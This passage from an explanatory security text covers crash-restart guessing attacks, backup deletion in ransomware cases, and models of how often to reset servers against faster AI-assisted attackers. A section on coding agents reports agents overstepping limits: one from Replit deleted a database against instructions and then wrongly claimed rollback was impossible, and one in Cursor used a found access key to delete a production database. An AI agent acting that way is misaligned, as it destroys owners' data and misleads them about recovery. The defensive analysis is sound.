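Kelly Shortridge made the best-known case for the triad from the engineer's side. *The Red Pill of Resilience* (2017) pointed out that Chaos Monkey, a tool that kills servers at random to test whether a service survives, also makes it very hard for an intruder to stay. In *Controlled Chaos*, Shortridge and Forsgren (2019) built on this by recommending design rules under which owners ban remote logins to servers and crash any server that writes to its own disk. An intruder then has to work entirely in memory, and loses everything when the server shuts down. They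 call the principle "reverse uptime", because administrators used to be proud of a server that had run for years, but each extra day gives an intruder more time.

Part of Shortridge's argument is about office politics, since software engineers already want servers they can replace easily, which help them release new versions. According to InfoQ's *How to Integrate Infosec and DevOps Using Chaos Engineering* (2019), she sees the triad as a way to build in security that suits the whole organisation and keeps making attacks harder. She worked for Capsule8, which sold security software for such servers. The slides contain no measurements of what attackers do when servers are repeatedly replaced.

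The claim about costs also assumes that attackers find it expensive to adapt and automate. Edwards (2021), in *Resiliency Part 3 of 3*, first published on Capsule8's own blog, says that an intruder who wants to stay on such servers has to become "far more agile, adaptive, automated". That was expensive in 2021, but the description now also fits the JADEPUFFER agent. Short-lived servers still erase an intruder's work, but repeating that work is less of a burden for an AI agent than for a person.

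### Does automatic restart give attackers unlimited guesses?

Automatic restarts can also help an attacker. Suppose the shop's web server has a flaw that lets an attacker overwrite part of its memory. To do more than crash the program, the attacker usually needs to know where parts of it are in memory. Operating systems make this difficult by choosing the positions at random, a defence called address space layout randomisation. A wrong guess normally crashes the program, which would limit the attacker to one guess if the program stayed down, but a restart within a second lets the attacker keep guessing.

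Bittau, Belay and colleagues (2014), in *Hacking Blind*, showed that such guessing works. Their automated tool took over three different server programs, each with fewer than 4,000 requests, in about 20 minutes. The tool needed a particular kind of memory flaw, a service that restarts after crashing, and a way to tell whether each request caused a crash. It did not need a copy of the program. The computer scientist Adrian Colyer, in a 2016 blog post about the paper, also called *Hacking Blind*, described the lesson as a choice between security and availability.

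The risk of restarting a crashed service depends on whether its memory layout stays the same. However, Evans, Nguyen-Tuong and Knight (2011) calculated in *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses* that switching to a new random layout after each crash barely helps against some attacks.

Take an attacker who has to guess the whole layout at once and learns nothing from a wrong guess except that it was wrong. There are N equally likely layouts. If the layout never changes, the attacker crosses off each failed guess, and the right one is equally likely to come first, second or last. The average number of tries is

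(1 + 2 + … + N) / N = (N + 1) / 2

or about N/2. If the layout changes after every guess, crossing off is useless, and each try succeeds with probability 1/N. Let E be the average number of tries. The attacker always makes one try, and with probability 1 − 1/N is then back at the beginning:

E = 1 + (1 − 1/N) × E, which gives E = N

So constant change at most doubles the attacker's work. Evans and colleagues cite an attack on an older 32-bit system with 65,536 possible positions, which took 216 seconds on average. Doubling that gives the defender about three and a half more minutes. If there are so many positions that guessing would take a century, doubling the time adds little useful protection.

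The result is completely different when the attacker can learn a fixed secret piece by piece. Suppose the secret has four parts with 256 possible values each, and the attacker can tell when one part is right. With a fixed secret, each part takes 128.5 tries on average, so all four take 514. Now suppose the secret changes after every wrong guess. Any mistake makes the parts already found worthless, and the attacker has to get four right in a row. The average becomes

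256 + 256² + 256³ + 256⁴ ≈ 4.3 billion

which is more than eight million times as many. *Hacking Blind* belongs with the piece-by-piece attacks. Its tool needed only a few thousand requests on modern 64-bit systems because what it had learned from one crash was still true after the next.

Many servers handle requests with worker processes copied from one parent process, so a replacement worker has the same memory layout as the one that crashed. This lets an attacker learn the layout through repeated crashes. The first defence is to start each replacement from scratch with fresh randomisation. A crash-only service that restarts the whole process already does this, but a microreboot doesn't, because it restarts a component inside a process that keeps running.

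Changing the layout on a timer is weaker unless the timer is very fast. With the four-part secret and a change after every hundredth guess, the attacker has about a 1 in 1,100 chance of succeeding in each round and needs roughly 110,000 guesses on average. At the speed of the 2014 attack, that takes about nine hours. Evans and colleagues mention one form of randomisation that engineers could renew every tenth of a second, which would slow the program by 14%. They recommend changing the layout both on a timer and after crashes, since a clever attacker may find a way to test guesses without causing a crash.

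The second reply is to limit restarts. If the shop's server restarts automatically at most ten times an hour, an attack that needs 4,000 crashes takes more than two weeks. The drawback is that someone who only wants the shop closed can send ten bad requests and wait. Evans and colleagues would accept this, because an outage usually does less harm than stolen or corrupted data. An owner who loses her customers after four hours might prefer to slow the restarts down gradually. (Restarts can also cause outages without any attacker.)

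The easiest defence against a guessing attack is an alarm for repeated crashes. Thousands of crashes in 20 minutes are hard to miss if anyone is counting them, but customers of a crash-only service don't see the crashes, and its owner won't either unless she asks for a report. The recovery manager in the eBid experiment alerted a human when a failure kept recurring, as happens during a guessing attack.

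Evans and colleagues found that changing the memory layout gives no advantage against an attacker who doesn't need to know it. An attacker can exploit a mistake in the shop's ordering logic, or use a stolen password, wherever the program is in memory. For memory flaws, though, the crashes are useful to the defender too. If the server records the request that came before each crash, an engineer can trace the flaw and fix it, which makes further guesses useless.

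## Can data be rolled back to a clean state when the attacker targets the backups?

In August 2023 attackers encrypted every server at CloudNordic, a Danish hosting company. Within about a week the company had new name, web and mail servers running, but most customers had lost everything they stored with it. LowEndBox's *Danish Cloud Hosting Provider, CloudNordic, Loses All Client Data After Ransomware Attack* (2023) includes a translation of the company's statement to customers, which described each kind of new server as "without data".

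The bicycle shop's owner can rebuild her web server from an image, but her orders exist only in the database and its copies. The data is also harder to check than the server, because the database changes with every order and a row an intruder added looks much like one a customer added.

### Snapshots, logs and locked copies

A snapshot is a read-only record of a disk at one moment. Most storage systems can make one almost instantly because they leave the old data where it is and write changes elsewhere, rather than copying the disk. For the same reason, a snapshot often sits on the same equipment as the original, or at least in the same account.

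A transaction log can fill the gaps between snapshots. A database writes each change to this log before changing its tables. Suppose a shop copies its database at 2 a.m. and someone deletes the orders at 3.42 p.m. The owner can load the 2 a.m. copy and replay the log up to 3.41 p.m. This is called a point-in-time restore, and it loses a minute of orders instead of nearly 14 hours' worth. It works well when the damage is sudden and obvious, but if an intruder has been making small changes for weeks, replaying the log repeats those changes too.

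An immutable backup is a copy that nobody, including an administrator, can alter or delete before a set date. Immutability doesn't repair data that was already damaged when it was copied. Cohesity's *REDLab Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) describes tests in which some backup jobs finished successfully but had saved data that ransomware had already encrypted or corrupted. Cohesity sells backup systems, but this finding doesn't promote them.

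### Fourteen nightly copies and a 20-day intruder

Suppose a database owner makes a copy every night, deletes each copy after 14 days, and discovers an intruder who broke in 20 days ago. The oldest copy was made six days after the break-in, so none of the copies is certain to be clean. A dwell time (the time between break-in and discovery) of 20 days isn't extraordinary. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) reports a median of 14 days, although long espionage cases account for much of the recent rise.

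She doesn't have to throw everything away, because some kinds of data are easier to check than others.

| What she has | Can she trust it? | What she can do |
|---|---|---|
| The web server's disk | No | Rebuild from a new image |
| Database accounts and permissions | Not in any copy | Recreate them from a written list |
| Passwords and keys | No | Replace them all |
| Orders from before the break-in | Probably | Compare them with emailed confirmations |
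| Orders from the last 20 days | Partly | Check them against the payment company's records |

At 120 orders a day, the last row covers 2,400 orders. The payment company can confirm that a customer paid £40, but not where the shop should send the pedals.

Comparing the oldest copy with the newest shows what changed in between, such as a new account or a different bank account for refunds. It can't show what the intruder did in the first six days, because those changes are in every copy. The 20-day figure is also only an estimate, based on the earliest trace anyone found.

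Also keeping one copy a month for a year would help the owner a lot. The newest copy from before the break-in would then be at most 51 days old. She wouldn't want to reopen the shop with it, but she could compare the current accounts, prices and addresses with it and investigate the differences. The twelve extra copies would cost less than doubling the number of nightly ones.

### Removing the intruder's changes and keeping everyone else's

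Researchers have tried to automate this sorting. *Undo for Operators* (Brown and Patterson, 2003) describes an e-mail server with an undo function, intended mainly for administrators who had made a mistake. A separate program records each user request, such as "deliver this message" or "delete that one", before it reaches the server. After an accident, the administrator restores the whole server to an earlier snapshot, fixes the cause, and replays the recorded requests.

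The recording captures what users asked for, not what the faulty server did with it, so the replay can correctly deliver a message that a bad spam filter destroyed. Sometimes the new history contradicts what a user has already seen, for instance when a message she read yesterday is gone. The system then puts a note in her mailbox to explain.

Brown and Patterson tested it with a simulated load of 10,000 users at the busiest time of day. Recording added about half a second to a typical mail-reading session, and a 120 GB disk could hold about three weeks of requests. Rewinding took almost ten minutes with a method that could itself be undone. The storage system's own restore function took about eight seconds but destroyed all later snapshots.

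Replay was the slow step, running only 1.3 times as fast as the original traffic, so 30 busy minutes took about 23 minutes to replay. At that rate, 20 days of constant peak traffic would take about 15 days. Real traffic is lighter at night, and the researchers saw ways to speed up replay, but rewinding far could still take a long time. Brown, Chung and colleagues (2004) later tested the tool with human operators and found benefits as well as behaviour that needed improvement.

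Nobody attacked the server in the 2003 tests. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2010) object in *Intrusion Recovery Using Selective Re-execution* that the design can't handle an attacker who works outside the recorded requests, for example by guessing the administrator's password. This seems a little harsh, since the rewind would erase that attacker's changes and the replay wouldn't bring them back. Requests that an intruder sends from a stolen user account are a bigger problem, because the replay would repeat them unless someone found and removed them first.

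Kim and colleagues designed Retro from the start to recover from intrusions. It runs on a single Linux machine and records which programs read and changed which files. The administrator has to identify the action that began the intrusion, such as a network connection. Retro then restores the files that this action changed and works forward through everything that depended on them. It reruns a legitimate program only if the program's input would have been different without the attack.

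Suppose an intruder adds an account to the machine's password file, and a user called Alice logs in afterwards. Her login reads the altered file but uses only her own line, which the intruder hasn't touched. Retro can check for this and leave most of her session alone. In a test of this example, such checks reduced the number of processes that Retro had to repair from 513 to 58.

Kim and colleagues tested Retro on ten attacks. Two came from a decoy machine on the internet, two were their own attempts to make repair difficult, and six came from earlier research. Retro repaired six of the ten without help. In two others, someone had to confirm that a login session belonged to the attacker, and in the last two, someone had to redo certain operations by hand. In the hardest case, one of those last two, the intruder had replaced the program that handles remote logins, so every later login depended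 on the attack. Retro could list the affected sessions, but Kim and colleagues admit that repeating them all would be impractical on a real system.

The overhead and log volume depend on the machine's workload. A website for submitting conference papers had 35% overhead and produced about 4 GB of logs a day. A machine that constantly compiled software or served small files had 89–127% overhead and produced 100–150 GB a day. A 2 TB disk would hold about a year of the website's logs but only two weeks of the heavier ones, which would not go back far enough for the 20-day intruder. Having a spare processor core removed most of the website's slowdown.

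Retro also depends on the intruder being unable to alter the core of the operating system, the logs or the saved copies. Kim, Chandra and Zeldovich began to extend the method to several machines in *Recovering from intrusions in distributed systems with DARE*, but built only an early prototype. An attacker who can delete the saved copies can prevent the repair on either system.

### How attackers get to the copies

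Attackers encrypted the disks of CloudNordic's servers along with both its primary and secondary backups. The company's best estimate was that some servers had carried a dormant infection for some time. During a move between data centres, staff connected those servers to the internal network used to manage all the company's servers. From there, the attackers reached the central administration and backup systems.

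Code Spaces, a company that stored programmers' code, closed after a 12-hour attack in June 2014. The intruder had entered its control panel at Amazon's cloud service and demanded money. According to a notice preserved by the blogger Dissent (2014) in *Code Spaces destroyed in wake of extortion demand*, the intruder had not got into any of the machines. The intruder didn't need to, because the control panel was part of the control plane, the accounts and tools that create and delete machines. Staff changed the passwords, but the intruder had already created spare logins and, on noticing the change, began deleting. By the time staff regained control, all the disk snapshots and most of the data and backups were gone.

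The company had called some of these copies "offsite". Network Computing's *Code Spaces* argues that data in two regions of a cloud service isn't in two places if one console controls both. The order of steps also matters when evicting an intruder. Changing one password warned the attacker while other logins still worked. It would have been safer to protect the backups first and then disable every login at once.

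Attackers have since learned to look for the protections too. Microsoft's *Storm-0501's evolving techniques lead to cloud-based ransomware* (2025) describes a criminal group that took over an administrator account at a large company that had no second login check on the account. The group copied the company's data out, then deleted snapshots, restore points and whole storage accounts in bulk. Resource locks and immutability policies blocked some deletions, but the group removed several of these locks and policies and continued deleting.

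By the strict definition, the data under the removed policies was never in an immutable backup. Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, lets customers test an immutability policy before locking it, and an administrator can delete an unlocked policy. That may be why some policies failed while others held, although Microsoft doesn't say so. Where the policies held, the group encrypted the data with a new key and then deleted the key. This also failed, because Azure keeps deleted keys for 90 days by default and the customer can restore them.

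The most quoted figures on attacks against backups come from an older survey by the security company Sophos. Elastio's *The 2026 DBIR Makes Recovery Your Ransomware Plan* reports that 94% of the ransomware victims surveyed said attackers had tried to compromise their backups, and that 57% of the attempts succeeded. Together, these figures imply that attackers compromised the backups of a little over half of all victims. Elastio sells checks on backups, but it did not conduct the survey.

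More recent figures from companies that mainly sell other things measure how well victims could recover. Sophos' *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026) surveyed 1,214 organisations whose data attackers had encrypted. Of these, 66% used backups to get data back, up from 54% a year earlier, and 48% paid the ransom, so at least 14% did both. The consultancy S-RM, which handled more than 800 incidents of all kinds in 2025, found that 69% of ransomware victims could mostly restore their systems, according to DLA Piper's *Key takeaways from the S-RM Cyber Incident Insights Report 2026* (2026).

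These numbers are better than the older survey might suggest. Defenders may have improved, or many attacks on backups may destroy only some of the copies, but the samples are too different to tell. Attackers also seem to be trying harder. Google Threat Intelligence Group saw them target the systems that run virtual machines in about 43% of the ransomware intrusions that Mandiant handled in 2025, up from 29% in 2024. An attacker who controls those systems can often delete the virtual machines' snapshots too.

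### When a coding agent deletes the database

AI agents have also deleted databases by mistake, using access their owners had given them or left unsecured. In July 2025 a coding agent from Replit deleted the production database of Jason Lemkin, an investor who was trying it out, although he had told it to make no changes. The agent then wrote that a rollback was impossible. Lemkin tried one anyway and it worked, because the platform still had an earlier version.

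Two cases in 2026 came closer to permanent loss. In one, Anthropic's Claude Code ran a command that deleted the entire cloud set-up of DataTalks.Club, an online course site, along with the database's automatic snapshots. Amazon's support staff found a copy that the site's founder couldn't see in his account, and restored it about a day later.

In April an agent in the programming tool Cursor deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. The agent used an access key it had found in an unrelated file to send a single command to the hosting company, Railway, and the deletion took nine seconds. Railway kept the backups in the same storage volume as the database, so the command deleted them too. The newest copy that PocketOS had elsewhere was three months old. Railway eventually recovered the data from its own copies.

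In both 2026 cases, the provider happened to have a copy outside the customer's control. A malicious agent with the same key could have done the same damage just as quickly. Nine seconds is too short for anyone to read an alert and intervene, so protection has to be in place beforehand.

### Keeping a copy out of reach

The cheapest protection for the bicycle shop is separate login credentials for the backups. The nightly backup program needs permission to add copies but not to delete or overwrite them. It should send the copies to an account at a different provider, with its own password and second login check. Network Computing suggests limiting deletion to one account and keeping that account's key fob in the office safe. The owner rarely needs to delete a backup by hand, so the inconvenience is small.

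Delayed deletion helps if an intruder gets hold of that account too. A request to delete a copy takes effect only after, say, 30 days, and the owner receives an alert in the meantime. Someone has to read the alert, and it should go somewhere the intruder can't silence it. Administrators must also be unable to shorten the delay, or it will fail in the same way as the removable locks in the Storm-0501 case. Delayed deletion raises storage costs and may keep customer data longer than the customer wants.

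The only good way to test a backup is to restore it. DLA Piper advises companies to test restores regularly, including their assumptions about time and data integrity. Once a week, the shop's owner could have a program load the latest copy onto an isolated machine, count the orders, record how long the restore took, and compare the database accounts with her written list. Comparing the accounts would expose a hidden administrator account within a week, while copies from before the break-in still existed.

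### Rollback can bring the flaw back

Restoring an old copy can also bring back old security weaknesses. Suppose the owner goes back to last month's server image and database. The image lacks the update that closed the flaw the intruder used. The database still contains the account of an employee who left two weeks ago and the stolen passwords that customers have since changed.

Signing system images doesn't prevent a downgrade attack, in which an attacker makes a system run an old, genuine version with a known flaw, because the old version's signature is still valid. The usual defence is a minimum version number that can go up but never down. Many phones store this number in protected memory and refuse to start any older version.

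This defence hinders fast recovery. If Saturday's update breaks the shop's checkout, the owner wants Friday's version back within a minute, but the hosting platform can't tell her request from an attacker's.

One compromise is to raise the minimum version number only after the new version has run properly for a while. Android phones can do this once an update has started successfully. Until then, both the owner and an attacker can go back to the old version. For an urgent security update, the owner may prefer to raise the minimum immediately. If something then breaks, she has to release a corrected version with a higher number, perhaps the old program with only the security fix added.

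Rolling back data and programs separately also helps. The owner can load last month's orders into a database run by today's patched software, although she may have to convert them if the format has changed. She should keep the list of closed accounts and cancelled passwords outside the database so she can apply it to any copy she restores.

Before the shop goes back online, the owner has to start patched servers on a network with no internet connection, load the data, remove unknown accounts and replace every key. Brown and Patterson similarly put the repair between the rewind and the replay, so that the old problem wouldn't damage the data again. If the owner still doesn't know how the intruder got in, she can't be sure she has patched the right flaw. She could then reopen only the pages customers need to place an order, and keep the administration pages offline until she finds out.

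## How often must a system be reset to keep an attacker out?

The owner of the bicycle shop rebuilds her web server every night. That is more than enough if an intruder needs a month to get back in, but it achieves very little if the intruder needs ten minutes. A simple model covers the cases in between.

### The attacker's share of the time

Suppose the owner resets the server every T hours, and each reset removes the attacker completely. The attacker starts again at once and needs m hours on average to regain control. Assume also that the re-entry time follows an exponential distribution, so the chance of success in the next minute is the same however long the attempt has lasted. This is roughly true of guessing passwords at a steady rate.

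The chance that the owner still controls the server t hours after a reset is then e^(−t/m). Adding up these chances over a whole cycle gives the average time she keeps control, which is m × (1 − e^(−T/m)). The attacker has the rest of the cycle:

attacker's share = 1 − (m/T) × (1 − e^(−T/m))

Jones, Outkin and colleagues (2015) reach the same expression for the defender's share in *Evaluating Moving Target Defense with PLADD*, a study of defences that keep changing.

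| Average re-entry time (m) | Reset every (T) | Attacker's share |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 24 hours | 37% |
| 1 hour | 24 hours | 96% |
| 1 hour | 12 minutes | 9% |
| 30 seconds | 12 minutes | 96% |

Daily resets against an attacker that takes an hour to re-enter give the same result as 12-minute resets against one that takes 30 seconds, because the formula depends only on the ratio m/T. Hardening and faster resets can therefore substitute for each other. Making re-entry five times slower reduces the attacker's share exactly as much as resetting five times as often, so on this measure the owner can choose whichever is cheaper.

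Faster resets and hardening differ in how many break-ins they allow. With resets every 12 minutes, an attacker who needs an hour on average to get in succeeds in 18% of the cycles. That makes about 22 break-ins a day, lasting about six minutes each. If the defender instead keeps the daily reset and hardens the server until re-entry takes five days on average, the attacker still has access 9% of the time, but through one break-in of about 12 hours every five or six days. The 22 short break-ins are far more dangerous if the attacker wants to delete the database, which takes only seconds. One long break-in is more useful to an attacker who copies a large archive slowly to avoid setting off alarms.

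Resets also take time. If each one puts the server offline for 30 seconds, resetting every 12 minutes costs about 4% of uptime. For short intervals the attacker's share is roughly T/(2m), so with a reset that takes r hours the owner loses about

T/(2m) + r/T

of her time to one cause or the other. This is smallest when T = √(2mr). With a one-hour attacker and a 30-second reset, the best interval is a little under eight minutes, and she still loses about 13%. That calculation treats an hour offline as being as bad as an hour under the attacker's control, and most owners would much rather be offline. But if she wants the attacker's share below 1%, she has to reset every 72 seconds and spend over 40% of her time resetting.

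### Do resets delay the first break-in?

The model so far assumes that the attacker keeps getting in and the owner keeps throwing them out. She would also like to know whether resets put off the first break-in. Pal and Reuveni (2016), in *First Passage Under Restart*, give a general formula for how long a process takes when something keeps restarting it:

average time to finish = (average length of one attempt, including attempts cut short) / (chance that an attempt finishes before the restart)

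For the exponential attacker, the top is m × (1 − e^(−T/m)) and the bottom is 1 − e^(−T/m). The answer is m, whatever the value of T, so resets don't delay the first break-in at all. An attacker who makes no progress between tries has nothing to lose in a reset. (Changing a memory layout after every guess at most doubles the attacker's work for much the same reason.)

Real intrusions often have several stages, in which case a reset can destroy the attacker's progress. Suppose the attacker has to break into the web server, find a password there, and use it to take over the database. The time for each stage is again exponentially distributed, with an average of eight hours, so the whole attack takes about 24 hours on average without resets.

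Now the owner resets everything every four hours, and the attacker has to start again from the first stage. The attack succeeds only if all three stages fit into one cycle. On average the attacker completes half a stage in four hours, so the chance of completing three is

1 − e^(−0.5) × (1 + 0.5 + 0.5²/2) ≈ 0.0144

where the terms in the brackets stand for completing none, one or two. The attacker needs about 70 cycles, or 278 hours. A 24-hour attack now takes more than eleven days.

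If AI cuts each stage to one hour, the attacker can complete four stages in an average cycle, and the chance of success becomes

1 − e^(−4) × (1 + 4 + 4²/2) ≈ 0.76

The attack now takes about three and a half hours on average, compared with three hours without resets. Making the attacker eight times faster made the break-in happen about 80 times sooner. To bring the average back to 278 hours, the owner would have to reset the system about every nine minutes instead of every four hours.

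This delay depends on the reset undoing every stage. If the first of the three eight-hour stages is finding a flaw in the web server, the attacker still knows about the flaw after the rebuild, and the total falls from 278 hours to roughly 50. If the stolen password also keeps working, only one stage has to be repeated, and the total is back to 24 hours. A rebuild that leaves the old passwords in place may therefore not delay the attacker at all.

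Resets can even help an attacker. Pal and Reuveni show that occasional restarts shorten any process whose duration has a standard deviation larger than its average. Suppose an attack works within an hour nine times out of ten, but otherwise crashes the page it targets, and the attacker then gets in only after 100 hours. The average is 10.9 hours. Resetting the system every two hours cuts the average to 1.2 hours, because each reset restores the crashed page and lets the attacker try again. *Mean-performance of sharp restart I* (Eliazar and Reuveni, 2020) gives general criteria for when restarts at fixed intervals speed a process up and when they slow it down.

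### FlipIt

The reset model assumes that the attacker never gets tired or runs out of money. *FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels, Oprea and Rivest, 2013) treats the contest as a game in which both sides spend resources on every move and choose how often to move.

A defender and an attacker compete for one resource, such as a server or a password. Either can make a move at any time to take control of it immediately. Neither can see who has control without moving, so a player sometimes incurs the cost of a move that changes nothing. A player's score is the fraction of time they are in control minus the average cost of their moves per unit of time. Move costs are measured in time. If the unit is an hour and the defender's cost k_D is 0.1, a reset costs her as much as six minutes without control.

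In the simplest version, both players move at fixed intervals and choose only the length of the interval and a random starting point. Van Dijk and colleagues calculate the Nash equilibrium, the pair of intervals at which neither player can gain by changing only their own. When the defender's moves are cheaper than the attacker's, she scores

1 − k_D/k_A

and the attacker scores zero. Once the attacker's moves are cheaper, the defender scores zero.

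When k_D = 0.1 and k_A = 1, the defender resets every two hours in equilibrium and the attacker moves every 20 hours. One in ten intervals between resets contains an attack, on average halfway through, so the attacker has control 5% of the time. The defender has control for the other 95%, and resets subtract 0.05 an hour, so she scores 0.9. The attacker scores zero, because moves subtract the same 0.05 an hour that control adds.

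Now suppose AI makes attacks 20 times cheaper, so that k_A = 0.05. The attacker moves every 12 minutes and the defender every 24. The defender controls the server for a quarter of the time, but her resets cost as much as that control is worth, so she scores zero. The attacker controls it for the other three quarters and scores 0.5 after costs.

As in the reset model, the result depends only on a ratio, here the ratio of the two sides' costs. If the defender can cut the cost of a reset to 0.01, or 36 seconds of control, she scores 0.8 even against the low-cost attacker. Van Dijk and colleagues therefore recommend designing systems around low-cost resets, and they thought virtual machines especially promising. Hardening also improves the ratio for the defender, by raising k_A. But an attacker who runs an agent on someone else's stolen account may have a k_A close to zero, and no realistic reset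 has a lower cost.

The defender can also reset often enough that attacking isn't worthwhile. Suppose each attack uses resources worth an hour of control to the attacker. If the defender resets a little more often than every two hours, the attacker spends more on each attack than it gains on average, so an attacker that weighs the two will stop. If an attack uses only 0.05 hours' worth (k_A = 0.05), the defender would have to reset more often than every six minutes, and those resets would use resources worth as much to her as full control.

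### Should resets be predictable?

Fixed intervals have a serious weakness that the equilibrium doesn't show. An attacker who notices when each reset happens can soon work out the schedule, attack just after every reset, and keep control almost all the time. Van Dijk and colleagues call periodic resets a poor choice against such an attacker, unless the defender can reset so often that even a perfectly timed attack isn't worthwhile.

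Jones and colleagues give another example of the effect of timing, in which an attack always takes 18 hours, the owner resets every 24, and a reset doesn't interrupt an attack in preparation. An attacker who starts right after each reset has control for the last six hours of each day. If the attacker instead waits six hours before starting, the attack succeeds just after the next reset and gives the attacker control for nearly 24 hours out of every 48, which is nearly twice the share of time with half as many attacks.

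The defender can counter this by resetting at random times. If the waiting times follow an exponential distribution, knowing when the last reset happened doesn't help the attacker predict the next one. Van Dijk and colleagues prove that the attacker can then do no better than move at fixed intervals, as if it couldn't see the defender's moves. With k_D = 0.1 and k_A = 1, random resets averaging one an hour are enough to drive the attacker away, and the defender scores 0.9.

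Random timing doesn't help the defender much when attacks require few resources. With k_A = 0.05, she scores at most about 0.06 using random timing, and the attacker scores 0.76. She can do slightly better by waiting a minimum time after each reset and then adding a random delay, since two resets in quick succession are a waste. In simulations this raised her score by 15% to 140%, but for these parameters the increase is only from 0.06 to 0.08.

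Later researchers have changed the players while keeping the game's rules. *BG-FlipIn* (2025) adds insiders, and in *QFlip* (2019) one player uses reinforcement learning to work out when to move.

### What the attacker remembers

In FlipIt, the attacker's moves don't get easier with repetition. They do in PLADD, a game by Jones and colleagues, where each attack takes a random time to succeed but the attacker is faster after the first success. The defender can use a "take", which removes the attacker but leaves their knowledge useful, or a "morph", which also makes that knowledge worthless, so the attacker has to start again at the original speed.

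Rebuilding the shop's server from the same image is a take. Patching the flaw, changing the passwords or switching to different software could be a morph. Suppose the first break-in takes 24 hours on average and every later one takes an hour. If the daily resets are only takes, the attacker controls the server for an average of 96% of each cycle after the one in which the first break-in happens. If every reset is a morph, breaking in takes an average of 24 hours again after each reset, and the attacker's average share of control stays at 37%.

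Jones and colleagues then asked when morphs are worth their extra cost to a defender who wants to make the attacker give up. In much of the range they examined, morphs added nothing because frequent takes achieved this at lower cost. Morphs were worthwhile when they cost little more than takes and the attacker learned a lot from a success. The defender's best choice often switched abruptly from never using morphs to using them at almost every reset, though the change was more gradual when attacks cost very little. The report says that practical advice would need costs and speeds from real attacks, which the game doesn't supply.

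### Rotating servers

Self-cleansing intrusion tolerance (SCIT) avoids most of the downtime by keeping spare servers. Arun Sood and colleagues at George Mason University developed it for websites and similar services. *SCIT Based Moving Target Defense Reduces and Shifts Attack Surface*, by Nagarajan and Sood, describes a version in which five virtual servers are online while three others load a clean image. After a set "exposure time", each online server goes offline for cleaning and a fresh one takes its place, whether or not anyone has noticed an intruder.

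Frequent resets require spare machines. If a reset takes 30 seconds and a server is online for 12 minutes, the owner needs only about one spare for every 24 servers. Bangalore and Sood (2009), in *Securing web servers using self-cleansing intrusion tolerance (SCIT)*, cut a web server's exposure time to less than a minute with little increase in response time under load. Sood also argues, in *New intrusion tolerance software fortifies server security* (2008), that resets limit data theft because intruders copy data slowly to avoid alarms, and each reset interrupts the copying.

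Nagarajan and Sood measured how long one rotation delays an attacker who uses ready-made tools against a known weakness. The rotation took 44 seconds. If it came while the attacker was guessing passwords, the attacker needed another 166 seconds to find the new server and start guessing again. Nagarajan and Sood count this as a success because the delay is almost four times as long as the rotation.

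The reset model is less encouraging. If re-entry took 166 seconds on average, an attacker would have control for 99% of a four-hour exposure, the length that Nagarajan and Sood use elsewhere in the paper. With a one-minute exposure, the share would be about 16%. The figure of 166 seconds covers only the repeated steps, so full re-entry could take longer. But it comes from an experiment published in 2014 or earlier, with no AI. (Sood is also affiliated with SCIT Labs, a company named after the method.)

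A newer design resets a server when the estimated chance of a break-in gets high, instead of on a schedule. *Intrusion Tolerance for Networked Systems through Two-Level Feedback Control* (2024) reports faster recovery with this method. However, the method needs an accurate detector, and an attacker can trigger needless resets by causing false alarms.

### Replicas that outvote an intruder

Rotation protects servers that keep no important data. Castro and Liskov's *Proactive Recovery in a Byzantine-Fault-Tolerant System* describes a way to reset machines that hold important data. Several replicas (copies of the same service) each keep all the data and carry out the same requests in the same order. A client accepts an answer only when enough replicas agree on it.

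To withstand f compromised replicas, the system needs 3f + 1 in total, so it needs four to tolerate one compromised replica. Three replicas deciding by majority vote wouldn't be enough. A compromised replica may refuse to answer, so the system must be able to continue with one answer missing. But the missing replica may be honest and merely slow, in which case one of the answers received could be false. With four replicas, two honest answers would still outvote the false one.

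Earlier systems of this kind worked only as long as fewer than a third of the replicas were compromised during the system's whole life. A patient attacker could eventually exceed that limit by compromising replicas one at a time. Castro and Liskov reset the replicas in turn, so the limit applies only within a "window of vulnerability", roughly the time it takes to reset them all. The system keeps working however many replicas the attacker compromises over the years, provided that fewer than a third are compromised within the same window.

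The resets happen on a timer because a compromised replica can behave perfectly normally until the attacker has enough of them. For each replica the procedure is:

1. A hardware timer interrupts the machine and starts a small recovery program from memory that an intruder can't change.
2. The replica replaces the keys it uses to communicate with the others, so that nobody can impersonate it with the old ones. A separate security chip holds its permanent key and never reveals it.
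3. The replica compares its copy of the data with fingerprints from the others and fetches any part that is out of date or corrupt.
4. The next replica takes its turn. The resets are staggered so that enough replicas are always working.

With four replicas, Castro and Liskov achieved vulnerability windows of 2 to 10 minutes with little effect on response times. Sousa, Bessani and colleagues describe the same approach and mention loading a clean operating system at each reset.

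For the bicycle shop, this would solve part of the problem that restarts leave unsolved. If an intruder adds a hidden account directly to one replica's database, the next reset removes it, because the other three copies don't contain it. But if the intruder uses the owner's stolen login to request the account, the request is valid and all four replicas carry it out.

### Why identical replicas fail together

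Replication helps only if one break-in doesn't make the next one much more likely. Suppose an attacker tries all four replicas and has a 5% chance of taking over each one within a window. If the attempts are independent, the chance of taking over two or more is 1.4%, compared with 5% for a single server. If all four share the flaw that the attack depends on, an attack that works on one works on all of them, so the chance is 5%, no better than with one server.

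Making the replicas independent isn't enough either if the attacker is very good. Once the chance of taking over each replica within a window exceeds about 23%, an attacker is more likely to take over two out of four replicas than one standalone server. *Highly Available Smart Grid Control Centers through Intrusion Tolerance* (2012) states that, in general, resets must happen faster than intrusions.

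Castro and Liskov acknowledge that strongly correlated failures would make their technique useless. They suggest running replicas on different operating systems, in different places and under different administrators. They also suggest using different programs that provide the same service, which is called software diversity. The bicycle parts shop would need four database programs that give identical answers to every request, and that would be a lot of work for a shop like this.

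A cheaper option is to change the software at each reset. Castro and Liskov suggest randomising it anew every time a replica recovers. They admit that this randomisation isn't very strong by itself, but the attacker has only until the next reset to break it. In *System on Chip Rejuvenation in the Wake of Persistent Attacks*, Sheikh, Shoker and Esteves-Veríssimo (2023) propose rebuilding the processor itself with a different design each time, using chips that software can rewire, but they had not yet tested this.

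### Which assumptions fail against an AI attacker that learns?

An AI attacker threatens the replicated design through speed alone. Suppose a window lasts ten minutes and an attacker needs 24 hours on average to take over a replica. If the replicas fail independently, the chance of losing two of the four in one window is about 1 in 3,500. If the attacker needs only an hour on average, the chance is about 1 in 9, so a 24-fold increase in speed makes success about 400 times as likely. Castro and Liskov claim protection for identical replicas only against attacks that take longer than the window.

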